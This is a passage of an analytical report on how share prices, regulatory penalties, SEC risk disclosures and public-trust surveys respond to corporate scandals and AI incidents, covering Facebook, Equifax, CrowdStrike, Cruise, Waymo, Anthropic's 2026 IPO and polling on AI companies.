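Facebook's shares fell by 6.77% on the first day of trading after the Cambridge Analytica reports, according to Jeleskovic and Wan (2024) in *The impact of Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data scandal*. Other technology shares fell too, and the Nasdaq index lost 2% that day, partly because of European plans to tax technology companies' revenue, according to Shen (2018) in *Why Facebook Suddenly Shed $35 Billion in Value*. Subtracting those two points leaves a fall of about 4.8%, or $26 billion. The shares kept falling, and were down for the year by 26 March, when the Federal Trade Commission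 (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, confirmed that it was investigating, as Shen (2018) reported in *Facebook Stock Is in the Red for the Year*. At their lowest point, they had lost almost 20%.

The recovery followed two pieces of good news. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before Congress on 10 April, and the shares rose 4.5% that day, though Fortune (2018) reported that they were still about 11% below their earlier price. Two weeks later the company reported that its revenue and user numbers were still growing. BloombergQuint's *Cambridge Who?* calculated that Facebook had by then regained $66 billion in market value. TheWrap's *What Scandal?* reported the shares' return to their old price on 10 May, and CBS News' *Facebook Shares Bounce Back To Pre-Scandal level* said the recovery took eight weeks from the first reports of the scandal. In July, The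 Drum's *Facebook moves on from data scandal as stock reaches all-time high* (2018) described the company as relatively unscathed.

Investors had apparently feared that users would leave or that Congress would impose strict new rules, and they bought the shares back when neither happened. A data scandal also threatens Facebook's revenue less than a retailer's, because the revenue comes from advertisers and users pay nothing. The misuse of data had not harmed the advertisers, and they had little reason to leave as long as the users stayed.

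Jeleskovic and Wan also asked whether the affair damaged other technology companies. They followed 37 American technology shares in the Nasdaq 100 index and found that these beat expectations by an average of 0.89% over the first four trading days, though the gain then faded. Rivals may have benefited briefly from Facebook's trouble, but the benchmark index included Facebook, and a fall in such a large company lowers the index and makes other shares look better by comparison. The finding does rule out an immediate collapse of confidence in the whole industry.

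On 26 July 2018 Facebook's shares fell by 19%. The $119.4 billion loss was then the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook's US$120B Thursday loss worst single-day wipeout in U.S. history* (2018). The fall followed financial results and forecasts that reflected several causes, so it is not clear evidence of a delayed reaction to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, though Jeleskovic and Wan connect the two.

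In Facebook's *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018), finance chief David Wehner said revenue growth would slow by several percentage points in each of the next two quarters. He cited exchange rates, new privacy choices for users, and a shift towards Stories, a format that earned less from advertising. The company had lost about a million monthly users in Europe, which it attributed to the GDPR, the EU's new data protection law. It also planned heavy spending in areas including security, virtual reality and marketing, and expected its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, to fall from 44% to the mid-30s over several years.

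A drop from 44% to 35% removes a fifth of the profit on each dollar of revenue. That alone is about as large as the fall in the share price, although investors had already expected part of it. The scandal may have contributed, since it gave Facebook a reason to spend more on security and offer users more control over their data. But the EU had adopted its law two years before the scandal, and exchange rates had nothing to do with it. Investors learned about all these causes within the same hour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook stock plunges in biggest one-day drop in stock market history* notes that the fall took the shares back only to where they had stood in early May.

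The legal penalty came a year later, in July 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 FTC order by deceiving users about their control over their data, according to *FTC Imposes $5 Billion Penalty and Sweeping New Privacy Restrictions on Facebook*, a notice from ICPEN, a network of consumer-protection agencies. It was the FTC's largest fine against a technology company. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and its revenue the year before was nearly $56 billion (MPR News, 2019), so the fine equaled about a month's sales. Facebook had warned investors in April that the fine might reach $5 billion, and its shares rose when newspapers reported the figure in July. Investors had prepared for a penalty of that size and were probably relieved that the settlement left the advertising business intact.

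Estimates of Facebook's reputational loss depend heavily on the end date used. Shareholders had lost about $100 billion at the low point in March, about 20 times the eventual fine, but they had recovered the full amount by eight weeks after the first reports.

### How long recovery took elsewhere

The credit bureau Equifax took much longer to recover. In September 2017 it announced that hackers had taken personal records, including Social Security numbers, of more than 140 million Americans. Its shares lost about a third of their value in little more than a week. Kamiya and colleagues note that they were still down by almost a quarter two months after the announcement. The shares did not return to their earlier price until mid-2019.

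On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11% that day and by more than a third within about two weeks. They returned to their earlier price in November, about four months later.

CrowdStrike's shares recovered sooner than Equifax's, even though CrowdStrike had harmed its own paying customers. Equifax's customers are mostly lenders, and the people whose records it lost had rarely chosen to deal with it. If losses depended only on harm to paying customers, Equifax should have lost little beyond its legal costs. But those costs were unusually large and uncertain, and the company faced lawsuits and investigations until it reached a settlement worth up to $700 million in July 2019. Equifax had also failed to fix a known flaw in its software, which raised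 doubts about how carefully it ran the rest of its business. CrowdStrike's mistake had a clear cause, and the company withdrew the update within hours. Any of these differences could explain the gap in recovery time, and two cases are too few to show which did.

A return to the old price is an incomplete recovery if the market has risen in the meantime. American shares gained roughly a fifth in the two years Equifax's shares took to recover, so its investors still had much less than if they had held shares in an ordinary company. A share price can also recover because of a new product or a good year while some customers remain wary.

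Sales are a more direct sign of lasting damage. Kamiya and colleagues matched each company that had lost financial data with a similar one in the same industry that had not suffered a successful attack, and compared the two from three years before the attack to three years after it. Annual sales growth at the attacked companies fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to their matches. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), a summary of the working paper, reports a drop of 5.4 points among retailers, whose customers can easily shop elsewhere. The attacked companies' credit ratings also stayed lower for three years, by an average of about a third of a step on the rating scale. The sales estimate is only marginally significant, but it suggests that some customers leave over a period of years, whereas share prices react within days.

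### What companies changed

Compared with their matches, attacked companies also became 19 percentage points more likely to have a board that explicitly oversaw risk across the whole firm, usually through a committee. They gave their chief executives fewer stock options and more ordinary shares with restrictions on selling. Stock options reward risk-taking because the holder gains if the share price rises and loses little if it falls. Bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the chief executive's pay.

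These changes are the best evidence so far that managers and directors connect a loss with its cause, but they are mild. Total pay did not fall significantly, and chief executives were not significantly more likely to lose their jobs. Lower-ranking managers may take more of the blame. Equifax, for example, replaced its chief information officer and chief security officer eight days after announcing the breach. New committees are also easier to count than improvements in security, and the study does not test whether the attacked companies suffered fewer breaches later.

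The firmest changes at Facebook came from the regulator. The FTC's 2019 order made the company restructure its handling of privacy from the board down and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, with civil or criminal penalties possible for a false statement. The shares had recovered from the scandal long before then, so investors were putting little pressure on the company to accept such terms. The 2012 order is a discouraging precedent, because it had already required Facebook to be honest about privacy and, according to the FTC, Facebook violated it.

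Facebook did announce one costly change before the fine. In the July 2018 call, Zuckerberg said the company was investing so much in security that it would significantly reduce profits. The shares fell 19% the next day. To the extent that investors sold because of that spending, they were objecting to the remedy. The shares had recovered from the scandal itself eleven weeks earlier.

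## Share prices and company disclosures after AI incidents

The United States has no general law requiring companies to report AI incidents as they must report data breaches, and many of the companies involved are not publicly traded. Researchers have therefore produced only a few event studies of AI incidents, and the results are less precise than those for breaches.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, with larger falls at small companies and after more recent failures. They fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

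That ranking roughly fits the pattern from other industries. An inaccurate service fails the customers who pay for it, whereas a biased hiring tool mostly harms applicants, who aren't its maker's customers. A safety failure can hurt paying passengers or passers-by. But the 120 events fall into four groups of about 30. If a typical share price varies by 3% over three days, a gap between two groups of that size has to exceed about 1.5 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap between thefts of financial data and thefts of other data was only 0.86 points.

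### The five-bank study

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger effect. The average cumulative abnormal return after AI incidents at five American banks and financial firms was −21.04%, compared with an average fall of about 1% after hackers took financial data.

A large loss at one firm would not be enough to produce this average across five firms. If each firm counts once and four of them lost 1%, the fifth would have to lose 101%. So either the share prices of several firms collapsed, which is rare for banks outside a financial crisis, or the abnormal returns accumulated over a long period.

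As an example of the second explanation, a share that trails its expected return by 0.35 points a day will be 21 points behind after 60 trading days, without a single large fall. Over 60 days, a bank also publishes results, interest rates move and loans go bad. These events tend to hurt bank shares together, so five banks may provide little more evidence than one. Durongkadej and colleagues call the firms' loss "short-term" and give a three-day window only for the effect on the wider financial industry. That effect was −0.13%, about as much as prices move in an uneventful morning.

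They also found that the firms with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without them. The incidents may have done lasting harm, but it is equally possible that the firms were already in trouble, which would depress their share prices regardless of what their AI systems did. The −21% figure is too unreliable to use as an estimate of what an AI incident costs.

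A small fall in share price can also mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang and three co-authors that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Share prices move when investors are surprised. If investors expect a carmaker's driver-assistance system to cause several crashes a year, they pay less for the shares beforehand and learn nothing new from the next crash. The company still bears a cost, but it takes the form of a lasting discount in the share price, which can't be detected by measuring price changes over a three-day window.

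### What companies tell investors

American listed companies must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a company that misleads investors about one can face lawsuits. The filings are therefore a rough guide to which AI harms companies and their lawyers expect to cost shareholders money.

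Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with later AI incidents. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and sorted both into the same 24 types of risk. Language models did most of the sorting, and human coders who checked samples largely agreed with the results. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after the event.

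In 845 of these cases (44.5%), the company disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 99 it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in seven it had dropped the warning by its next filing. In the remaining 950, almost exactly half, it never disclosed the risk.

| Incidents | Share whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures (errors, false output, security flaws) | 33% |
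| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups of people | 53% |
| Harm to society as a whole | 78% |
| Social system harms (disinformation, damage to news media, concentrated power) | 98% |

The rows overlap because the first and last group incidents by what went wrong, while the middle three group them by who was harmed. Two incidents in November 2024 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the extremes. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of failure Alphabet had already warned about in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that kind of harm in its filings before or after the incident.

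The half counted as disclosed is a generous figure, because a general sentence about a company's AI was enough to count. Such sentences account for almost half of the valid matches. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warnings to mention the specific product or harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies eventually disclose the risks for which someone can hold them to account. People whose privacy is violated can complain to a regulator or claim compensation, but nobody can sue over damage to public debate. The changes over time partly support this argument. Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the risk in 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that demeaned groups of people. Since then, the figure has been 3%. For social system harms, it has fallen only from 99% to 96%.

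Other facts fit less well. Companies began disclosing many kinds of AI risk at once after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which looks more like general alarm about AI than a response to particular legal claims. Amazon and Apple seldom disclosed even system failures, perhaps because no single failure matters much to companies so large.

A filing does not show what an incident cost, so a missing warning could mean that the harm cost the company nothing or that the company kept quiet about the expense. The first seems more likely for most social harms, because a warning takes little effort to write and gives some protection against shareholder lawsuits. A cautious lawyer therefore has good reason to include any risk that might turn out to be expensive. The lawyers left out the same harms that evidence from polluters suggests investors would ignore.

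Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched the filings that 21 companies made in the year after each of 307 AI incidents. The companies mentioned four incidents specifically and another three through a related lawsuit or investigation. They mentioned none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI. Most of the seven incidents they mentioned had led to legal proceedings or large accounting charges. The property company Zillow, for instance, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that had used an algorithm to buy and sell homes.

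Share prices can react to incidents that companies leave out of their filings, because investors can read about them in the newspapers. But without disclosure, investors have to guess how much an incident cost the company, and researchers lack the direct cost figures they need to estimate the reputational loss.

### Bard's mistake and the price of falling behind

On 8 February 2023, Reuters reported an error in an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. The Nasdaq index fell 1.7%, so Alphabet fell about 6 percentage points more than the index, a difference worth almost $80 billion.

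The error hurt nobody, and no regulator fined Google for it. A day earlier, Microsoft had presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and investors worried that Google would lose its dominance in search. The mistake was a sign that Google was behind, so the fall is better evidence of how investors price capability than of how they price safety. By mid-May, after Google had shown new AI products, the shares were above their earlier level.

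Investors also react to AI capability across the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorted companies by how closely their shares follow AI-related stocks. The most exposed companies earned higher returns than the least exposed, and the gap was larger around the release of major AI models.

### Cruise, Waymo and the power of a permit

Cruise was the self-driving taxi business of General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe, accused the company of misrepresenting their safety, and said Cruise had not at first shown officials the footage of the dragging. Two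 days later, Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide. It then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

GM's shares fell by about 2% on the day of the suspension, but that day GM also withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, and the strikers closed another of its factories. The shares rose by about 9% on 29 November, when GM announced a $10 billion share buyback and lower spending on Cruise. Neither change shows the effect of the crash alone. Chincholikar and Chawla found a clearer figure in GM's filings, $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise.

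Customers had little to do with the end of Cruise's taxi service. Cruise was losing more than $700 million a quarter and earned very little from fares, so it had few sales to lose. Its value lay in a future market that it could enter only with permits. The regulator took those away in California within about three weeks of the incident, before a fall in demand could have shown up in the accounts. In December 2024, after Cruise had resumed some testing with human drivers on board, GM itself decided to stop funding the taxi service, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition.

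The pedestrian was a third party, and the case closely followed the pattern for harm to third parties, in which the authorities impose the penalty. The penalty was severe because Cruise needed permits to operate and could not make up for losing them by offering riders discounts.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has had a similar but milder experience. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

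Riders could no longer take freeway trips, so a drop in total rides would partly reflect the ban. Trips that never used a freeway are a better test of whether riders left, because the ban didn't affect them. If those trips fell more than in earlier Novembers, some riders had presumably lost confidence. Half a million rides a week rules out a mass departure, but not a loss of several percent.

Alphabet's share price cannot settle whether an AI incident reduced the value of the subsidiary involved. If a subsidiary makes up 3% of a group's value and loses 10% of its own value overnight, the group's shares should fall by 0.3%, but they may easily move by 1.5% that day for other reasons.

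### Why share prices reveal little about AI laboratories

The same dilution affects Google's AI business, because its parent company, Alphabet, also sells advertising and cloud computing. Microsoft's share price reflects its sales of Windows and Office as well as its stake in OpenAI. Independent laboratories pose a more basic problem because private companies have no daily share price. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but had to leave it out because it filed nothing with the SEC. Funding rounds put a price on private companies, but they happen months apart, and each price reflects every new model, contract and scandal since the previous round.

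Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose to close part of this gap. They want the SEC to add AI incidents to the events companies must report promptly, and they want to reverse the 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting.

AI news also distorts the benchmark that an event study depends on. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a legal tool that Anthropic released in February 2026. Shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after the announcement, although none of them had announced any news of its own. An incident at one AI company could similarly lower the shares of other AI companies if investors expect stricter rules, or raise them if investors expect customers to switch.

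Both reactions distort the estimate. If rivals rise on a company's bad news, an index that includes them rises too, and the calculation overstates the company's loss. If rivals fall, the calculation counts part of the damage as a general market movement. A very large company, such as Facebook in 2018, can also distort the index by itself. If a company makes up a tenth of the index and falls by 8%, it pulls the index down by 0.8%. With a β of 1.2, the calculation then attributes almost one percentage point of the company's own loss to the market.

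### What Anthropic's share price can enforce

Anthropic was the first of the independent laboratories named here to have a daily share price. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it expected to sell shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the number on sale from 825 million to 980 million. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous share offering. The shares closed their first day, 19 November, at just over $97, while American indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

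Investors were plainly eager, but a first-day rise mostly shows that the sellers could have charged more. It cannot show whether doubts about safety had lowered the price investors were willing to pay. An event study like the one on British companies would need 260 trading days of earlier prices, which Anthropic will not have until about December 2027.

The buyers got almost no say in how Anthropic is run. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), after Anthropic filed for the sale on 26 October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. Through a joint company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control only once the number of co-founders in the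 joint company has stayed below three for 90 days.

Shareholders at other companies can punish managers by voting out the directors or selling to a bidder who will. At Anthropic, neither threat works without the consent of the founders or the trust. The public's stake is also small. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the 980 million on sale were little more than 5% of the company.

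A low share price would still hurt in other ways. New capital would cost slightly more. Anthropic sold 956 million shares for about $79 billion. At a price 10% lower, it would have needed to sell another 106 million shares, or about 0.6% of the company, to raise the same sum. Employees who hold shares would lose money and might leave. The founders would lose money too, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so only a fifth of any loss would fall on their own fortunes.

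Listing may matter more for what the company says than for its share price. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares on offer were set aside for ordinary savers. All shareholders can sue if the company misleads them about something material. A false claim to have run a safety test could now deceive investors as well as the public, and lies to investors brought the heaviest losses in other industries. This threat would not apply if the company openly weakened a pledge, because that would deceive nobody.

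The founders' control also protects them from shareholders who think safety costs too much. Zuckerberg, who controlled most of Facebook's votes, could keep spending on security after the share price fell 19% in July 2018. Anthropic's founders have similar freedom to keep an expensive promise or abandon it. If they abandoned one, the trust could use its board majority to replace the managers, but its power to choose that majority can be amended.

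## What surveys of trust show

Most AI laboratories have no share price to study, but pollsters can ask the public about any company people have heard of. Surveys measure how much people say they trust a company, so they can test whether an incident lowers this stated trust, but not whether the company loses business.

### What a survey has to measure

To show that an incident reduced trust in a company, a pollster has to ask the same question about that company by name before and after the incident, and also ask it about a similar company that had no incident. Suppose 40% of people trust company A before a scandal and 30% afterwards, while trust in a rival falls from 45% to 39%. Trust in the whole industry was probably falling, so the scandal explains only about four points of A's ten-point drop.

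Even those four points could be due to chance. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about four points when nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the changes at two companies, each rated by different people, raises that margin to about six points. The comparison also understates the damage if the scandal hurts the rival too, as Volkswagen's scandal hurt other German carmakers.

Asking people how their opinion has changed is a poor substitute for asking their opinion at both times. PYMNTS's *Poll* reports that in a November 2018 survey, 48% of Americans said they viewed Facebook more negatively than six months earlier. But people who disliked Facebook in November may not have remembered what they thought of it in the spring.

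Very few surveys of AI companies meet these conditions. Many cover AI in general or the whole industry. For example, in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), an American poll from 13 November, YouGov asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group, so the results cannot show which leaders lost trust.

Other series are too new. YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) draws on daily tracking that began that February. Between March and July, the share of British AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell from 35.8% to 30.7%. YouGov guarantees only that more than 100 people answered in March. If the sample was close to 100, the March figure alone could be off by nine points, more than the entire fall.

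The best evidence comes from the polling company Morning Consult, which has asked Americans about specific brands for years, and from the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations.

### How much people trust AI companies now

Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* (autumn 2026). Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

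The American figure is similar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) also highlights this figure. Even more of those surveyed, 67%, doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

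Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported that surveys on both sides of the Atlantic had found even less trust in AI's makers than in AI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results from a Morning Consult poll of 1,048 US adults on 6 May. In that poll, 36% said they trusted AI "not at all". Only 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% agreed that the companies respond quickly when their products cause harm.

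Only 12% agreed that trustworthy people run these companies, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people do, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement. Many Americans seem to have no settled view of the people in charge, which makes it hard for those people to lose the public's trust.

Trust also differs widely between countries. Laughlin reports that net trust in ChatGPT, the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it, was 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada.

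### Facebook before and after 2018

The closest thing to a proper before-and-after test is Morning Consult's polling on Facebook, which began before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. *The Steady Decline of the Facebook Brand in America* (Piacenza, 2021) reports that 18% of American adults viewed the company unfavourably before the scandal and 35% did by October 2021. Net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, had halved from 40 points in 2016 to 20.

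Part of that decline was industry-wide. The share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, with similar falls among Republicans and Democrats, according to Pew figures reported by MediaWell. Fortune (2018) reported on 14 March, three days before the Cambridge Analytica story, that Apple had dropped from 5th to 29th in the Harris ranking and Google from 8th to 28th.

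In the next ranking, Facebook fell 43 places to 94th, the largest drop of any brand, according to MediaPost's *Facebook's Reputation Takes Serious Hit* (2019). Axios' *Facebook's reputation is sinking fast* (2019) reported smaller declines for Google and Apple. Ranks exaggerate such movements because many companies in the middle of the table have similar scores. Still, the timing of Facebook's drop and its size relative to other companies' declines suggest that the scandals hurt Facebook's reputation beyond the industry's general decline.

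The surveys do not separate the effect of Cambridge Analytica from that of Facebook's other problems in the same year, which included a hack affecting up to 30 million users and complaints about misinformation and political bias. Piacenza argues that most brand scandals are largely forgotten within six months, and that Facebook's reputation declined because new ones kept occurring. The gradual rise in unfavourable views fits that explanation better than it fits a single decisive loss of trust.

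The damage seems to have been limited to the Facebook name, since Morning Consult's ratings of Instagram and WhatsApp, which Facebook also owned, had not changed by October 2021. Users may not have known who owned the apps, or may have judged each one by their own experience. But the distrust did extend to products sold as the company's own AI. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported that the public trusted Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, less than Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

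People also noticed some failures more than others. A technical fault took Facebook's apps offline in the same week that Frances Haugen, a former employee, publicly accused the company of wrongdoing. About two thirds of Americans had heard at least something about the outage, and about half had heard at least something about Haugen's allegations. The outage interrupted every user's day, while most of the harm Haugen described fell on other people.

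Meta's reputation had not recovered five years after Cambridge Analytica. It ranked 97th in 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Tech titans dominate Axios Harris rankings*. Tesla shows that a recovery is possible. Axios (2025) reported that the company fell from 8th in 2021 to 95th in 2025, apparently because of the political activism of its chief executive, Elon Musk. Toyota ranked 4th in 2025, so the damage had not spread to carmakers in general. *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (The Harris Poll, 2026) listed Tesla among the companies whose reputations had improved most.

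### AI companies from 2021 to 2026

Public concern about AI has risen sharply only once since Pew began measuring it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 51% and 50% in the next two surveys and 52% in the latest, in June 2026.

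Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, when people first saw what chatbots could do. It then stayed level through three years of AI incidents. Incidents may have raised concern while useful products lowered it, but there is no sign that each new incident makes the public permanently more worried. Warnings may have a shorter-term effect. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings in September 2026.

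Morning Consult asks people every month whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing". Its tracker is the closest thing to a before-and-after test for individual companies. The table compares six of the ten AI brands in Laughlin's report.

| Brand | Trust, March–April 2026 | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 points |
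| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| Perplexity AI | 20% | 12% | 68% | −5.4 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

OpenAI's decline is too small to distinguish from chance. Laughlin reports monthly samples of 700 to 5,000 people per brand. With 1,000 people in each month, OpenAI's net trust could move by more than six points by chance, and with 5,000 it could move by about three.

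The fall at xAI, Musk's AI company, is harder to attribute to chance. Because so few people have an opinion of xAI, chance moves its net figure less, by about four points with 1,000 people a month. xAI lost about 4.5 points more than the other nine brands, which lost an average of one point. Its chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, which may have contributed. But Musk's politics may also have hurt xAI, as they apparently hurt Tesla, and Perplexity lost almost exactly as much trust without an incident as prominent.

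Average net trust in the ten brands rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline began as news emerged of AI-related layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. These events are a plausible cause, but the report does not test whether they lowered trust. Another chart in the report shows net trust at 11.7 for March and April 2026 combined, presumably because Morning Consult calculated it differently. If the method can shift the result by three points, a fall of less than four is weak evidence that trust declined.

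Changes in other countries are also evidence against incidents as the main cause. Net trust in ChatGPT fell by 1.4 points in the United States over the year but rose by 4.6 in Britain, 4.5 in Germany and 9.9 in India, although people in all these countries use much the same product. Either American news coverage of ChatGPT's failures was more damaging, or something else specific to the United States reduced trust.

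Politics is a likely influence on trust in technology companies. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. OpenAI ranked 68th overall in both years, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) and its 2026 ranking. A safety incident should worry supporters of both parties, so the wider gap at all five companies suggests that people judge companies partly by their perceived political allies.

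Anthropic ranked 15th in 2026, with only a one-point gap between the parties. Earlier that year it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Washington Times (2026) notes that Anthropic was new to the ranking, so there is no earlier score to help judge whether keeping this promise raised public trust in the company.

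The ranking also counts only people who are at least somewhat familiar with a company, about 325 for each one (Axios, 2026). In Morning Consult's tracker, almost three quarters of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic. Among those who do, about 65% trust it, compared with 58% for OpenAI. Anthropic's good reputation is mainly among the minority who follow the industry, and most of the public would have no trust to withdraw if it broke a pledge.

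### Use has grown without trust

Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026. Pew changed its question between surveys, but Morning Consult found almost the same increase, from 31% to 49%. In Morning Consult's polls, the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, and average net trust in AI brands was only about two points higher in April 2026 than in January 2025. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week and that their worries do not appear to stop them.

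Within each country, however, people who use AI are less worried about it than people who don't. The Tony Blair Institute found that 26% of weekly users in Britain saw AI as a risk to society, against 56% of non-users. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern between countries. Workers in India and Nigeria report high trust in AI and frequent use of it, while workers in Germany and Slovakia report low levels of both.

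These findings are compatible if many new users distrust AI. For example, if 31 of 100 people use chatbots, and 60% of them trust AI compared with 20% of the other 69, about 32 people trust AI in total. If 18 non-users then start using chatbots without changing their opinion of AI, there are 49 users, but still about 32 people who trust AI. Users are still more likely than non-users to trust AI, but the newcomers did not need to trust it to start using chatbots.

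Similarly, Piacenza found little change in the share of Americans who said they used Facebook daily, although among the youngest adults that share fell from 44% in late 2017 to 38% in 2021.

### Why distrust may not reduce use

People may care more about usefulness than about trust. King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the British public in 2026 and found that 48% would rather avoid AI, yet 43% said they would use it in future and only 26% said they would not. TechRadar's *It's not just you* describes a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, as did 55% of those aged 18 to 24. A student can, without contradiction, wish that chatbots did not exist and still use one because classmates do.

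People may also keep using AI but more cautiously, which user counts would not show. King's College London reported that more than 40% of people are limiting their use of AI. In the Pew survey, 42% of Americans used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. Those gaps could reflect distrust, although people also search for information more often than they need medical advice.

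Another explanation is that people trust the product but not the company behind it. In Morning Consult's tracker, Americans gave ChatGPT a net trust score of 18 points, but the score for its maker, OpenAI, calculated from the figures in the table, is only 9. Some of the difference may be because fewer people recognise OpenAI's name, since people without an opinion pull a net score towards zero. If the explanation is right, an AI company should lose users when its chatbot gives bad answers but not when it quietly drops a safety test.

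Distrust could also lead people to demand regulation instead of changing which products they use. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, found broad public support for governing AI. Someone who cannot make AI safer by cancelling a subscription might reasonably vote for a politician who promises to. Laughlin argues that a future Democratic government in the United States would have more reason to regulate the industry, because net trust among Democrats fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while net trust among Republicans stayed near 18. But most Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI well, which may weaken the demand for regulation.

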